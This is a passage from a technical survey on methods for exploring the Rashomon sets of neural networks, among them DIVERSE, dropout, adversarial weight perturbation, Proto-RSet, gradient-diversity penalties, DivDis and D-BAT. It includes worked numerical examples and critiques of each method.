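Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so γ lies between 0 and 2 and β between −1 and 1. The program draws the random vectors a and b once for each unit and then keeps them fixed. In an image network, units that detect the same pattern in different places share one γ and one β. When z is zero, every γ is 1 and every β is 0, so the network is the same as the original.

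Suppose z is (0.5, −0.3) and a unit has a = (0.4, −0.6) and b = (−0.5, 0.2). z·a is 0.38 and z·b is −0.31, which gives γ = 1.36 and β = −0.30. A weighted sum of 2 becomes 2.42, while a sum of 0.2 becomes −0.03, which the unit replaces with zero. This z strengthens the unit's strong responses and removes its weak ones. Other units have different random numbers, so the same z affects them differently.

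### Searching for disagreement

DIVERSE searches for useful values of z with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The algorithm draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and scores each one. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the best candidates, stretches the distribution along directions that have worked, adjusts the step size, and draws the next generation. The stretching is important because each entry of z affects every altered layer, so the best value of one entry depends on the others. When z has eight entries, the algorithm draws 10 candidates in each of 64 generations, for a total of 640 candidates.

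The score, or fitness, is

F(z) = D(z) · exp(−Δ(z)² / 2ε²)

Here D(z) measures disagreement with the original network on the training data. It is the average of the share of cases that get a different label and the total variation between the two networks' probabilities. Δ(z) is the relative change in the training loss. With ε = 0.05, a candidate keeps 61% of its disagreement score if its loss is 5% higher than the original's, 14% if it is 10% higher, and 1% if it is 15% higher. A candidate with a disagreement of 0.10 and a 5% higher loss therefore scores about the same as one with a disagreement of 0.06 and no change in loss.

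Eerlings and colleagues chose this gradual penalty so that the search would not discard diverse candidates near the limit. After the search, they enforced the limit strictly, keeping only the candidates within ε of the original network on validation data.

Because the formula squares Δ, it penalizes a lower loss as much as a higher one, even though a better network belongs to the Rashomon set. D compares each candidate only with the original, so the formula does not reward differences among the candidates.

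### Fast candidates, fewer good ones

Eerlings and colleagues tested DIVERSE on a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and on two deeper ones, for pneumonia X-rays and CIFAR-10. The table shows how long each method took to produce 640 candidates on the same hardware. The dropout method makes random changes to a trained network.

| Method | Digits | Pneumonia X-rays | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
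| Retraining | 1 h 58 min | 8 h 16 min | 12 h 37 min |
| Dropout | 1 min 57 s | 5 min 47 s | 6 min 30 s |
| DIVERSE | 3 min 16 s | 7 min 15 s | 8 min 42 s |

On CIFAR-10, DIVERSE was about 87 times as fast as retraining. But this compares the time taken to produce candidates, and not every candidate is a good model. On the two harder datasets, the eight-entry searches that produce 640 candidates found good models only at tolerances of 0.03 or more. Searches with 16 or more entries found none at any tolerance up to 0.05.

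Good models must exist in those larger spaces, because a z close enough to zero hardly changes the network, but the search did not find them. Eerlings and colleagues attribute this to the more complex search landscape of deep networks. The size of the first steps may be part of the reason. With a starting step size of 0.1, z·a is typically about 0.07 when z has two entries, 0.2 when it has 16, and 0.4 when it has 64, so the first candidates in a larger space distort every altered layer more. Searches that started with every entry of z near 1 instead of 0 also often failed on the harder datasets.

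Retraining gave the highest diversity in most cases, measured by ambiguity, discrepancy, viable prediction range and Rashomon capacity. Eerlings and colleagues describe exceptions only in discrepancy, where DIVERSE did better than retraining at looser tolerances on the digits and at the loosest tolerance on the X-rays. DIVERSE beat dropout on all four measures for CIFAR-10 and on all but the viable prediction range for the digits.

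This comparison gives DIVERSE an advantage because, for each tolerance, Eerlings and colleagues report its best configuration out of 300, chosen largely by the diversity measures used in the comparison, whereas dropout ran with its developers' preset values. Trying every starting point and step size for just the three smallest sizes of z would take almost 13 hours per tolerance on CIFAR-10, about as long as retraining 640 networks. A user could skip most of that search by starting at zero with a small step size, which worked on all three datasets.

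The X-ray results also suggest that the good candidates resemble one another. In one experiment with two entries in z and a tolerance of 0.05, the candidate that differed most from the original gave a different diagnosis for about 9% of the images. At least one good candidate differed from the original on only 10 to 11% of the images. Because there are two possible diagnoses, candidates that contradict the original on the same image must agree with each other. For CIFAR-10, the figures were about 9% and 19%, so the candidates varied more.

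Eerlings and colleagues also switched off the changes one layer at a time to see which caused the disagreement. Most of it came from early layers in the digit network, middle layers in the CIFAR-10 network, and early to middle layers in the X-ray network. Some changes in deeper layers reduced disagreement, so searching only the layers that increase it might work better. In a small trial, DIVERSE also worked on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, and produced diversity similar to that on the CIFAR-10 network.

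### Pushing one prediction to its limit

*Rashomon Capacity* explores Rashomon sets using adversarial weight perturbation. For a given input and class, this method looks for the good network that assigns that class the highest probability. It starts from the trained network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and stops when the loss reaches the limit. It then starts again for the next class or input. Eerlings and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it is too slow for large networks.

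For example, in the house-price regression, the predicted price of a house one standard deviation above average in area and one below in rooms is w₁ − w₂. This price rises fastest when w₁ increases and w₂ decreases by the same amount. Starting from the best weights, (0.5, 0.5), this path leaves the ellipse at (1.207, −0.207). The predicted price there is 1.41, the highest that any good model predicts for this house.

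The method can also stop too early. If the area is two standard deviations above average instead of one, the predicted price is 2w₁ − w₂, and the steepest path leaves the ellipse at about (1.03, 0.23). The model at that point predicts 1.84, but another good model predicts 2.63. *Rashomon Capacity* therefore warns that its estimates may still be too low.

The paper also proves that a few models are enough to measure disagreement about a single input. If there are c classes, some group of at most c models from the Rashomon set has the same Rashomon capacity for that input as the entire set, even if the set is infinite. With two classes, these are the models that give the lowest and highest probabilities for either class. But different inputs may need different models, so the method runs n × c optimizations for n inputs, or 100,000 for the 10,000 test images and 10 classes of CIFAR-10.

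In the experiments in *Rashomon Capacity*, altering one trained network revealed more disagreement than retraining 100 networks did. The paper calls this method less computationally intensive than sampling, but in later measurements on credit-approval data, it took 10.2 seconds per altered network, compared with 0.5 seconds per retrained one. The method could still take less computation overall if finding the same extremes by retraining required a very large number of networks.

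An analyst could, in principle, use the same procedure to test a consensus statement that ranks feature A above feature B. The search would raise B's attribution relative to A's, rather than a probability, until B's exceeded A's or the loss reached the limit. With 12 features there are 66 pairs, so 2,000 inputs would require up to 132,000 searches. A successful search would disprove the statement, but a failed one would not confirm it, because the search might have stopped too early.

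### Random changes and a weak guarantee

Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, apply dropout to a network after training instead of during it. Standard dropout removes each unit with probability p. Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit by a random number with mean 1 and variance α. Each set of random draws defines a new network, and the method keeps the networks whose loss is within the Rashomon set's tolerance.

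Hsu and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for Gaussian dropout. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the loss rises by no more than

(1/ρ) · Mᴷ · X² · [(mα + 1)ᴷ − 1]

where K is the number of layers of weights, m is the number of units in the widest layer, M limits the squared size of each layer's weights, and X² is the average squared length of an input. A small enough α therefore keeps nearly all the altered networks within any chosen tolerance.

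However, the guarantee is very weak for realistic settings. With two layers of weights, 1,000 units, and M and X² both equal to 1, α must be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to guarantee a loss increase of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. An α this small changes each unit by around 0.05%, while the experiments used values up to 0.6. In practice, measuring each altered network's loss shows whether the network is good.

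The proof also appears to have a gap. It assumes that the squared error never rises by more than the square of the change in the output. But if the correct output is 0 and dropout moves the output from 1 to 2, the squared error rises by 3, while the square of the change is only 1.

On six small tabular datasets, dropout mostly found more disagreement than retraining at the same tolerance. Adversarial weight perturbation found the most on the four datasets small enough for it, but took more than 1,000 times as long as dropout. The results may understate how much disagreement retraining can find, because Hsu and colleagues trained the original networks for 100 epochs and the retrained ones for fewer, only one to nine on the bank-marketing data. On that dataset, about 25% of the retrained networks were within a tolerance of 0.004, compared with 87.5% of the networks from Gaussian dropout.

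On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, retraining found more diverse networks than dropout. But each retrained CIFAR-10 network took 485 seconds, compared with about four for a Gaussian dropout network. Hsu and colleagues explain that the loss of a large network has many separate low points, and that retraining can reach different ones while dropout stays near one. They suggest combining the methods. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 100 dropout networks made from five retrained networks showed more disagreement than 100 made from one.

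Dropout is fast enough to use where the alternatives are impractical. Hsu and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around people in photographs, and kept versions whose average precision was within about one percentage point of the original's. These versions disagreed about the boxes in 30 to 50% of cases. In June 2026, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* still described dropout as a practical alternative to retraining and adversarial weight perturbation that requires much less computation.

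### The risk of choosing good models on test data

Eerlings and colleagues criticize the dropout method for using the test data twice, first to decide which networks are good and then to measure how much they disagree. Some networks pass the first step by luck.

Suppose an altered network for a two-class task is truly two percentage points less accurate than the original, the tolerance is one point, and the two networks disagree on 10% of cases. On a test set of 600 cases, the altered network has a 22% chance of appearing to be within the tolerance. About 140 of 640 such networks would therefore be wrongly included, and their disagreements would inflate the estimate for the Rashomon set.

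DIVERSE selects networks on validation data and measures their disagreement on test data. With a validation set of the same size, just as many networks would qualify by luck, but their accuracy on the test data would be two points lower on average, which would reveal the problem. Hsu and colleagues define the Rashomon set relative to the dataset the analyst supplies, so under their definition the lucky networks do belong. That definition is less helpful to someone who wants to know what equally good models would predict for future patients.

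### Replacing only the last layer

For some networks, freezing most of the weights makes it possible to describe all the good settings of the rest. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples, called prototypes. The early layers extract features from the image, the next layer measures how similar these features are to each prototype, and the last layer combines the similarities into a score for each class.

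Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the features and prototypes of one trained network and varies only the last layer. Training that layer alone is a form of logistic regression, so an ellipsoid around the best last-layer weights w* approximates the set of good weights w, as it does for additive models:

(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) ≤ 2ε

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

A network with 200 classes and 10 prototypes per class has 400,000 last-layer weights, so storing the matrix H at four bytes per entry takes 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only toward its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and a 16-megabyte matrix. The paper's figures are eight times as large, apparently because bits were counted as bytes. Across three image datasets and six architectures, computing the ellipsoid always took less than 20 minutes once the original network was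 trained.

The ellipsoid lets a user remove a prototype and immediately get a good model without it. Setting the prototype's weight to zero may not be enough, because other weights may also need to change. In the house-price example, changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0) raises the loss by 0.25, well over the tolerance of 0.1. If the weight on area also rises to between 0.72 and 1.18, the model is good again. Proto-RSet finds such adjustments automatically and warns the user if every good last layer needs the prototype.

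Donnelly and colleagues tested this with a bird classifier they had deliberately spoiled by adding colored squares to the training photographs of 100 species. They asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused on a square. On average, each person removed about 81 prototypes, which took Proto-RSet 2.1 minutes of computing and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. An earlier method based on retraining took 94 minutes to remove the same prototypes.

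The researchers removed nine of a skin-lesion classifier's 21 prototypes, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet produced a warning against removing a tenth prototype. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

Proto-RSet comes closer than the other methods in this section to providing what the consensus rule requires. The formula for the range of a weighted sum applies to any ellipsoid, so an analyst could check, within approximation error, whether one prototype counts for more than another in every good last layer. But the result holds only for the frozen features. A prototype that is essential in this network might be unnecessary in one with different features, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the entire Rashomon set.

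### How much variety lies near one network

All four methods search near one trained network. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead trains small adapters together for diversity. It lists random seeds, changes to activations, dropout and changes to the last layer as existing ways to explore the Rashomon sets of neural networks. Of these, only new random seeds start the search from a different point. Fort and colleagues had earlier found that sampling around a single training run gave less variety than retraining.

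A large language model may have a greater variety of good models near it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more of its noisy copies beat the original on a given task, although some of the gains came from better answer formatting. The copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, so such a copy may belong to the Rashomon set for mathematics but not to the one for chemistry.

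Gan and Isola also trained small networks to continue simple curves. A network trained on several kinds of curve had varied neighbors, while the neighbors of one trained only on straight lines behaved almost identically. An image classifier trained for a single task may therefore have less varied neighbors than a general language model.

Random noise can also miss good networks nearby. In a follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes at each of several noise levels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this found improved copies of 12 of 18 models. It found no improved copies of any model for the three behaviors that required the weights to lie in the narrowest regions. A counterexample to a consensus statement could lie in such a region.

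Eerlings and colleagues acknowledge that DIVERSE does not guarantee that networks which disagree will differ in interpretable or causally meaningful ways. For example, lowering the threshold at which a classifier reports pneumonia changes the diagnosis of borderline patients, but the classifier still relies on the same parts of the X-ray. Conversely, a network that relied on different parts of the X-ray but gave every patient the same probability as the original would get a fitness score of zero.

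## Training networks to rely on different inputs

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained up to 96 small networks together and added a penalty when two of them relied on the same inputs. They wanted to find one network that would still work on unfamiliar images, not to describe a Rashomon set, so the method does not exclude networks that are much less accurate than the best one.

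### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the labels and ignore more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. A feature that separates two classes at a single cut-off is therefore simpler than one in which the classes alternate across five bands.

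The paper's experiments used data with one simple feature and several complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect on it. This held for several architectures and training algorithms, and increasing the number of complex features did not change it. The paper also introduced images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the networks used only the digit.

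Even 100 retrained networks could therefore agree that the photograph does not matter, although a network that used it might be just as accurate.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as generally good for predictions on new data, though it can lead to shortcuts. The paper also finds that image tasks differ in how strongly they favor the bias.

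### A penalty on similar gradients

A model's input gradient lists how fast its output changes as each input feature increases. For a linear model, such as the house-price regression, this is the list of weights, but for a network it varies from one input to another.

Two models respond to the same features in the same way if their gradients point in the same direction. The dot product measures this by multiplying the two slopes for each feature and adding up the results. For networks f₁, …, fₙ, Teney and colleagues minimize

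Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇fᵢ(xₖ) · ∇fⱼ(xₖ)

The first sum is the ordinary loss of all the networks. The second adds up the dot products for every pair of networks at every training case xₖ, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. For a classifier, ∇f is the gradient of the score of the predicted class. The networks start from different random weights, since identical networks would receive identical updates.

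Penalizing similar input gradients makes the networks' predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training cases, because a small step changes a model's output by roughly the gradient times the step. The ordinary loss keeps the outputs alike at the training cases themselves. Penalizing similar weights would not work, because two networks can have different weights but compute the same function, with their hidden units in a different order.

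Ninety-six networks form 4,560 pairs, but a program can sum the dot products of their gradients without computing each one. The sum, with each pair counted twice, equals the squared length of the total gradient minus the squared lengths of the individual gradients. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of networks, and Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop.

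In the house-price regression, the weights (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95) have a dot product of zero. The first model uses only floor area and the second only the number of rooms. Each has a loss 0.0475 above the best, so both are good at the tolerance of 0.1. For a house above average in both features, no ranking of the two features by importance holds in both models.

If ε is below 0.0475, every good model gives both features a positive weight, so no two good models can have a dot product of zero. But two models can rank the features in opposite orders without a dot product of zero. The weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) do so and add only 0.018 to the loss.

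In this regression, no value of λ makes the plain dot-product penalty produce such pairs. With two models, the best solution is two identical models when λ is below 0.1, while above 0.1 the models can lower the total without limit by taking ever larger opposite weights. Penalizing the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients avoids this, because it ignores the gradients' lengths and is lowest at a right angle. As that penalty gets stronger, the solution approaches (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95). However, Teney and colleagues tried cosine measures on their classifiers and found them no better than the dot product.

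### Four pictures, one label

For their main test, Teney and colleagues made collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each kind of picture had two classes. In the 51,200 training collages, all four pictures matched the label, so any one of them was enough to determine it. In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, only one picture matched the label and the other three were random.

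The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units. Their input was each collage at 16 by 16 pixels, or 64 pixels per picture. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each group on each test set, averaged over five runs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this picture matches the label in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
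| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 diverse networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 16 diverse networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 32 diverse networks | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 64 diverse networks | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| 96 diverse networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 ordinary networks relied on the digit alone. Dropout and three other common ways to regularize training did little better, reaching at most 55% accuracy on any other picture. With the gradient penalty, each of the four pictures was used by some of the 32 networks in every run.

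Picking the best of many networks inflates these scores only slightly. The best of 96 networks that guessed at random would get about 51% on a test set of this size, well below the 61.7% for vehicles. The dip in the house-number score with 16 networks is probably noise, since the standard deviation between runs was ten points.

Larger groups of networks mainly helped with the harder pictures, and groups of 32 already achieved most of that gain. Even in large groups, more networks relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two pictures.

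### Different but less accurate

Few of these networks would belong to a Rashomon set with a small tolerance. Teney and colleagues report accuracy on the four special test sets but not on ordinary collages, where all four pictures match the label. The missing figures can be estimated because most of the specialists were close to chance on the other pictures. The best digit network in a group of 32 should get about 95% of ordinary collages right, and the best vehicle network not much more than 61%. An ordinary network gets 99.7%, so a tolerance of one percentage point would exclude both.

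Better training could not close the gap. The vehicle always matches the label, but a network this small cannot reliably tell a car from a truck in 64 pixels, so its accuracy can reach only about 68.7%. Even the best possible vote among predictions from the house number, clothing and vehicle would be right only about 90% of the time, because clothing and vehicle together are weaker evidence than the house number.

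Every network of this kind within one point of the best probably relies mainly on the digit, so "the digit matters more than the vehicle" may well be a true consensus statement. The consensus rule would wrongly reject it because of the vehicle network.

The penalty also helped on real photographs, where accuracy was measured in places unlike those used for training. In one dataset, the training images show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The penalty raised the best accuracy among 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1%, and the average from 62.0% to 64.4%. Teney and colleagues chose λ using the test images, because ordinary validation images could not show which networks would be accurate in new places.

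A network that works in new settings may be less accurate in familiar ones. Teney and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that relies on shape, which may be less accurate than one that relies on blue sky when nearly all the birds in the data are flying. The network they hope to find can therefore lie outside the Rashomon set. Their follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), is closer to the Rashomon question because it concerns models with indistinguishable accuracy on familiar data. Its method trains several models to be independent and then combines the features they find into one model.

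### An earlier version with a tolerance

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, had already penalized similar gradients, and they built a tolerance into their definitions. They call two classifiers locally independent if their input gradients are at right angles at every input. Tiny random changes to an input then cause uncorrelated changes in the two outputs. A "maximal set" is a largest possible group of classifiers that meets three conditions:

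- every member gets more than 1 − ε of the training cases right
- every two members are locally independent
- no other classifier with that accuracy is locally independent of them all.

A maximal set is a small sample of good models, but it cannot represent all of them. For example, the house-price models (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95) form a maximal set, because there can be no third independent model with only two features. An extra room never lowers the predicted price in either model, but it does in another good model, (1.2, −0.2). Someone who examined only the pair could wrongly conclude that all good models agree that an extra room never lowers the price.

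To find such sets, Ross and colleagues trained networks jointly, with a penalty on the squared cosine. One test used eight features, split into four pairs that each determined the label. Logistic regression classified 99% of the training cases correctly, but only 49 to 75% when just one of the four rules still held, because it had mixed the rules together, as ordinary networks also did. Four networks trained with the penalty each recovered one rule. Diversity did not reduce accuracy here because the researchers had built the data so that every rule worked perfectly.

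When a group had more networks than the data could support, training usually produced some with low accuracy rather than some with similar gradients. Checking each network's accuracy can therefore reveal that a group is too large.

With images, networks can easily avoid the penalty without relying on meaningfully different inputs. A network can have a huge gradient at a pixel that never changes in the data, which changes the gradient's direction without affecting any prediction. Two networks can also use alternate pixels of the same object. Ross and colleagues suggest first compressing images into a few meaningful numbers, then comparing gradients with respect to those numbers. Other methods compare networks' predictions on unlabelled data or the concepts they use.

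In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) used the penalty to train networks to predict hospital deaths from records of over a million intensive-care visits. They scored each group's combined predictions by AUC, the chance that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived. With all the data, the weakest penalty they tried did best in validation, and the AUC was 0.750, the same as for retrained networks. With only 1,000 training cases, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. A small dataset rules out fewer models, so the remaining ones can differ more in useful ways.

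Individual networks became gradually less accurate as the penalty on pairs of networks increased. An older method, which rewards networks for making different predictions on the training data, was much harder to control. It had no effect over a wide range of settings, and slightly beyond that range one network predicted death for everyone and the other predicted it for no one.

The penalty also exposed a misleading agreement among the ordinary networks. They tended to predict a lower risk of death for patients with more creatinine in the blood, which puzzled two intensive-care doctors because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. In a group trained with the penalty, one network linked higher creatinine to a higher risk, as the doctors expected. Other measurements carry much of the same information about the kidneys, so a network can give creatinine the wrong sign and still predict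 well. An analyst who only retrained the network without the penalty could have reported the wrong sign as a consensus. However, the AUC scores are for whole groups, so they do not establish that the network with the expected sign performed within a small tolerance of the best.

### Training one network after another

Teney and colleagues first trained their networks one at a time, penalizing each new network for gradients similar to those of earlier ones. On the collages, each network differed only slightly from the last, using another pixel of the digit but never a different picture. This continued through a very large number of networks, whether they compared each one with its predecessor or with all earlier ones. Training the networks jointly, which they had intended only as a baseline, worked much better.

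The digit covers 64 pixels, so small differences like these could give up to 64 networks gradients at right angles to one another, even if every network used only the digit.

Training the models one at a time fails in another way on the house-price regression. If the first model is the best one, with weights (0.5, 0.5), a second model at a right angle to it must have weights of the form (c, −c). The best choice of c is zero, so the second model predicts the average price for every house. Its loss is 0.95 above the best, more than nine times the tolerance. If the models are trained together, each can use a different feature, and each has a loss only 0.0475 above the best.

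OrthoP, a method from *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), nevertheless trains networks in sequence. It finds the few input directions that most influence the first network, removes them from the data, and trains a second network on what remains. In the regression, this would remove the direction (1, 1) and leave the same useless second model.

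Morwani and colleagues' networks had more inputs to rely on, 2,048 features from a large pretrained image network. On photographs of land and water birds, three directions in this feature space almost entirely determined the first network's predictions, although other directions also held useful information. They then measured what share of the more accurate network's errors a second network avoided. The share was 2.9% for two independently trained networks and 14.5% with OrthoP. On a two-class set of everyday photographs, it rose from 3.9% to 21.2%.

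They also report high accuracy for networks trained on the remaining directions. But the comparison of mistakes leaves out any extra errors the less accurate network makes, so a high share does not show that both networks are accurate.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) extended the idea from the inputs to every layer. After training each network, Yunis recorded the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices and barred later networks from using them. On the images that join a digit and a vehicle, the first networks relied entirely on the digit. Later ones relied heavily on the vehicle, and replacing cars with trucks made them wrong more than 60% of the time. Sequential training can therefore find a new feature if it blocks the old one thoroughly enough.

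Whether the later networks belong to the Rashomon set depends on the data used to measure the loss. Each network reached almost zero error on the training images, but error on the validation images rose from round to round. A definition based on training error would include all these networks, while one based on validation error with a small tolerance would exclude many of the later ones.

### Larger networks

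The same method failed when Yunis tried it on larger image classifiers. The networks resembled one another as much as retrained networks do, probably because each learned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalizing similar internal representations worked better. When Yunis reused each group's combined features for a new image task, accuracy was 35.7% for the networks trained with this penalty and 29.8% for retrained networks.

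None of the diversity objectives that Yunis tried on small language models clearly beat retraining. Their loss on unfamiliar text was between 7.65 and 7.72, compared with 7.68 for retraining. The penalty on representations made the models' internal representations look different, but the models still behaved much the same.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes how gradient penalties can also protect a group of networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Attackers often follow the gradient, so an attack on one network is less likely to fool another whose gradient points in a different direction. The paper's own method instead makes corresponding layers of different models orthogonal.

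Two other experiments show that rewarding diversity can make networks perform worse, though neither used input gradients. In *Virtual neural networks* (2026), which trains many small networks inside a larger one, adding a diversity term left accuracy at chance level. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded small language models for predictions that differed from another model's, which multiplied the spread of the predictions by 2.3 to 2.7. The added spread alone would have lowered the loss of the models' combined prediction, but the average loss of the individual models rose by 93 to 106% of that amount.

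## Training networks to disagree on unlabelled data

Two networks can have very different input gradients and still rely on the same object in a picture. A more direct way to tell their rules apart is to find inputs on which their predictions differ, but the labelled data may contain none. If every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds make the same predictions on all of them. The two networks make different predictions on a photograph of a cow in the desert, and detecting this difference doesn't require a label.

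*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used this example to introduce DivDis. In the same month, *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training). Both methods train several models to fit the same labelled data while making different predictions on a second, unlabelled dataset.

Lee and colleagues describe their approach as an extension of Rashomon sets. They start from all models whose loss is below a fixed limit, and treat two models as the same if they make the same predictions on the unlabelled data, even if they differ on other inputs.

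### Two measures of disagreement

D-BAT trains the first network in the ordinary way. It then trains a second network h₂ to minimize

L(h₂) + α · average of −ln[p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)]

where L is the loss on the labelled data, the average runs over the unlabelled cases, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would name different classes if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network is 90% sure of class 1. If the second is 80% sure of class 1, the bracket is 0.26 and the penalty is 1.35. If the second is instead 80% sure of class 0, the bracket is 0.74 and the penalty falls to 0.30. Any further network must disagree with all the earlier ones.

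DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, which share the earlier layers and train together. Its penalty for each pair of heads is the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled data:

Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the share of cases for which one head predicts class a and the other predicts class b. The penalty is zero when one head's predictions give no help in guessing the other's. A further term keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, usually that of the labelled data. Without it, a head could avoid the penalty by giving every unlabelled case the same class. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because a model and its exact opposite disagree about everything but rely on the same features.

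### An example with color and shape

Suppose the labelled data contain only red circles, which belong to class 1, and blue squares, which belong to class 0. Four rules fit these data perfectly, because a rule can give either class to red squares and either class to blue circles. The first model classifies by color. The table shows how much each rule differs from this model on two unlabelled datasets. In each dataset, the kinds of object present are equally common.

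| Second model assigns class 1 to | Red squares and blue circles: disagreement | Mutual information | All four kinds: disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red objects | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| circles | 100% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| anything red or round | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0.22 |
| red circles only | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0.22 |

If the unlabelled data contain only red squares and blue circles, D-BAT finds the shape rule, because it is the only rule that disagrees with the color rule on every unlabelled object. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for the same setup. DivDis does not find the shape rule, because its predictions are the opposite of the color rule's, so the mutual information between the two is as high as possible. DivDis's total penalty is lowest for a model that gives each class a probability of 50% for every unlabelled object.

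If the unlabelled data contain all four kinds, the shape rule is the only one with zero mutual information, and DivDis finds it. D-BAT now has a problem, because it also penalizes agreement about red circles and blue squares, on which both models should be right. Let q be the probability that the second model gives to the correct class for these objects. If the model is flexible enough to treat each kind separately, D-BAT's objective is lowest at

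q = 1 / (1 + α/2)

With α = 1, the second model assigns a probability of only 67% to the training labels. With α above 2, it gets every labelled case wrong and no longer belongs to the Rashomon set.

Pagliardini and colleagues say mutual information is the wrong measure in theory, because it does not count opposite predictions as diverse. But the table shows that the measure that finds the shape rule varies with the unlabelled data.

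### What the two methods achieved

The main test of DivDis used photographs of birds placed on pictures of land or water. In the labelled images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, while the unlabelled images included all four combinations of bird and background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination each method handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks and 33.4% for two networks trained with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues. Teney and colleagues had themselves used up to 96 networks.

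DivDis normally chooses between its heads by labelling 16 of the images on which they disagree most. Adding this selection step to the ordinary networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to rely on the bird. The extra labels therefore explain little of the gain.

Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks with D-BAT on handwritten digits in which each of the ten digits had its own color. On digits with random colors, an ordinary network recognized 12.3%, and the better of two D-BAT networks recognized 90.2%. The unlabelled data also had random colors, so only about one digit in ten had its usual color, which is close to the ideal case for D-BAT.

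In another experiment, each image showed a 0 or 1 joined to a 7 or 9, and either half was enough to predict the label. D-BAT produced one network that used the easier pair of digits and one that used the harder pair, and both were highly accurate on ordinary images. Two networks trained with the gradient penalty either lost accuracy or made little use of the harder pair. D-BAT can therefore find a different rule without leaving the Rashomon set if the data contain another rule that works about as well. Lee and colleagues similarly note that the heads of their network will not be diverse if only one function can reach a low training loss.

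DivDis has also come close to representing a whole Rashomon set, though a very simple one. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads to separate two classes of points on a plane, and the heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the labelled points. Twenty heads can cover this range because the boundaries differ mainly in their angle, whereas neural networks can differ in far more ways.

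### The right unlabelled data

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on unlabelled datasets with different spurious ratios. The spurious ratio is the share of cases in which the shortcut gives the right answer. In the color example, if shape is the true rule, the ratio is 0 when the dataset contains only red squares and blue circles, and 0.5 when it contains all four kinds.

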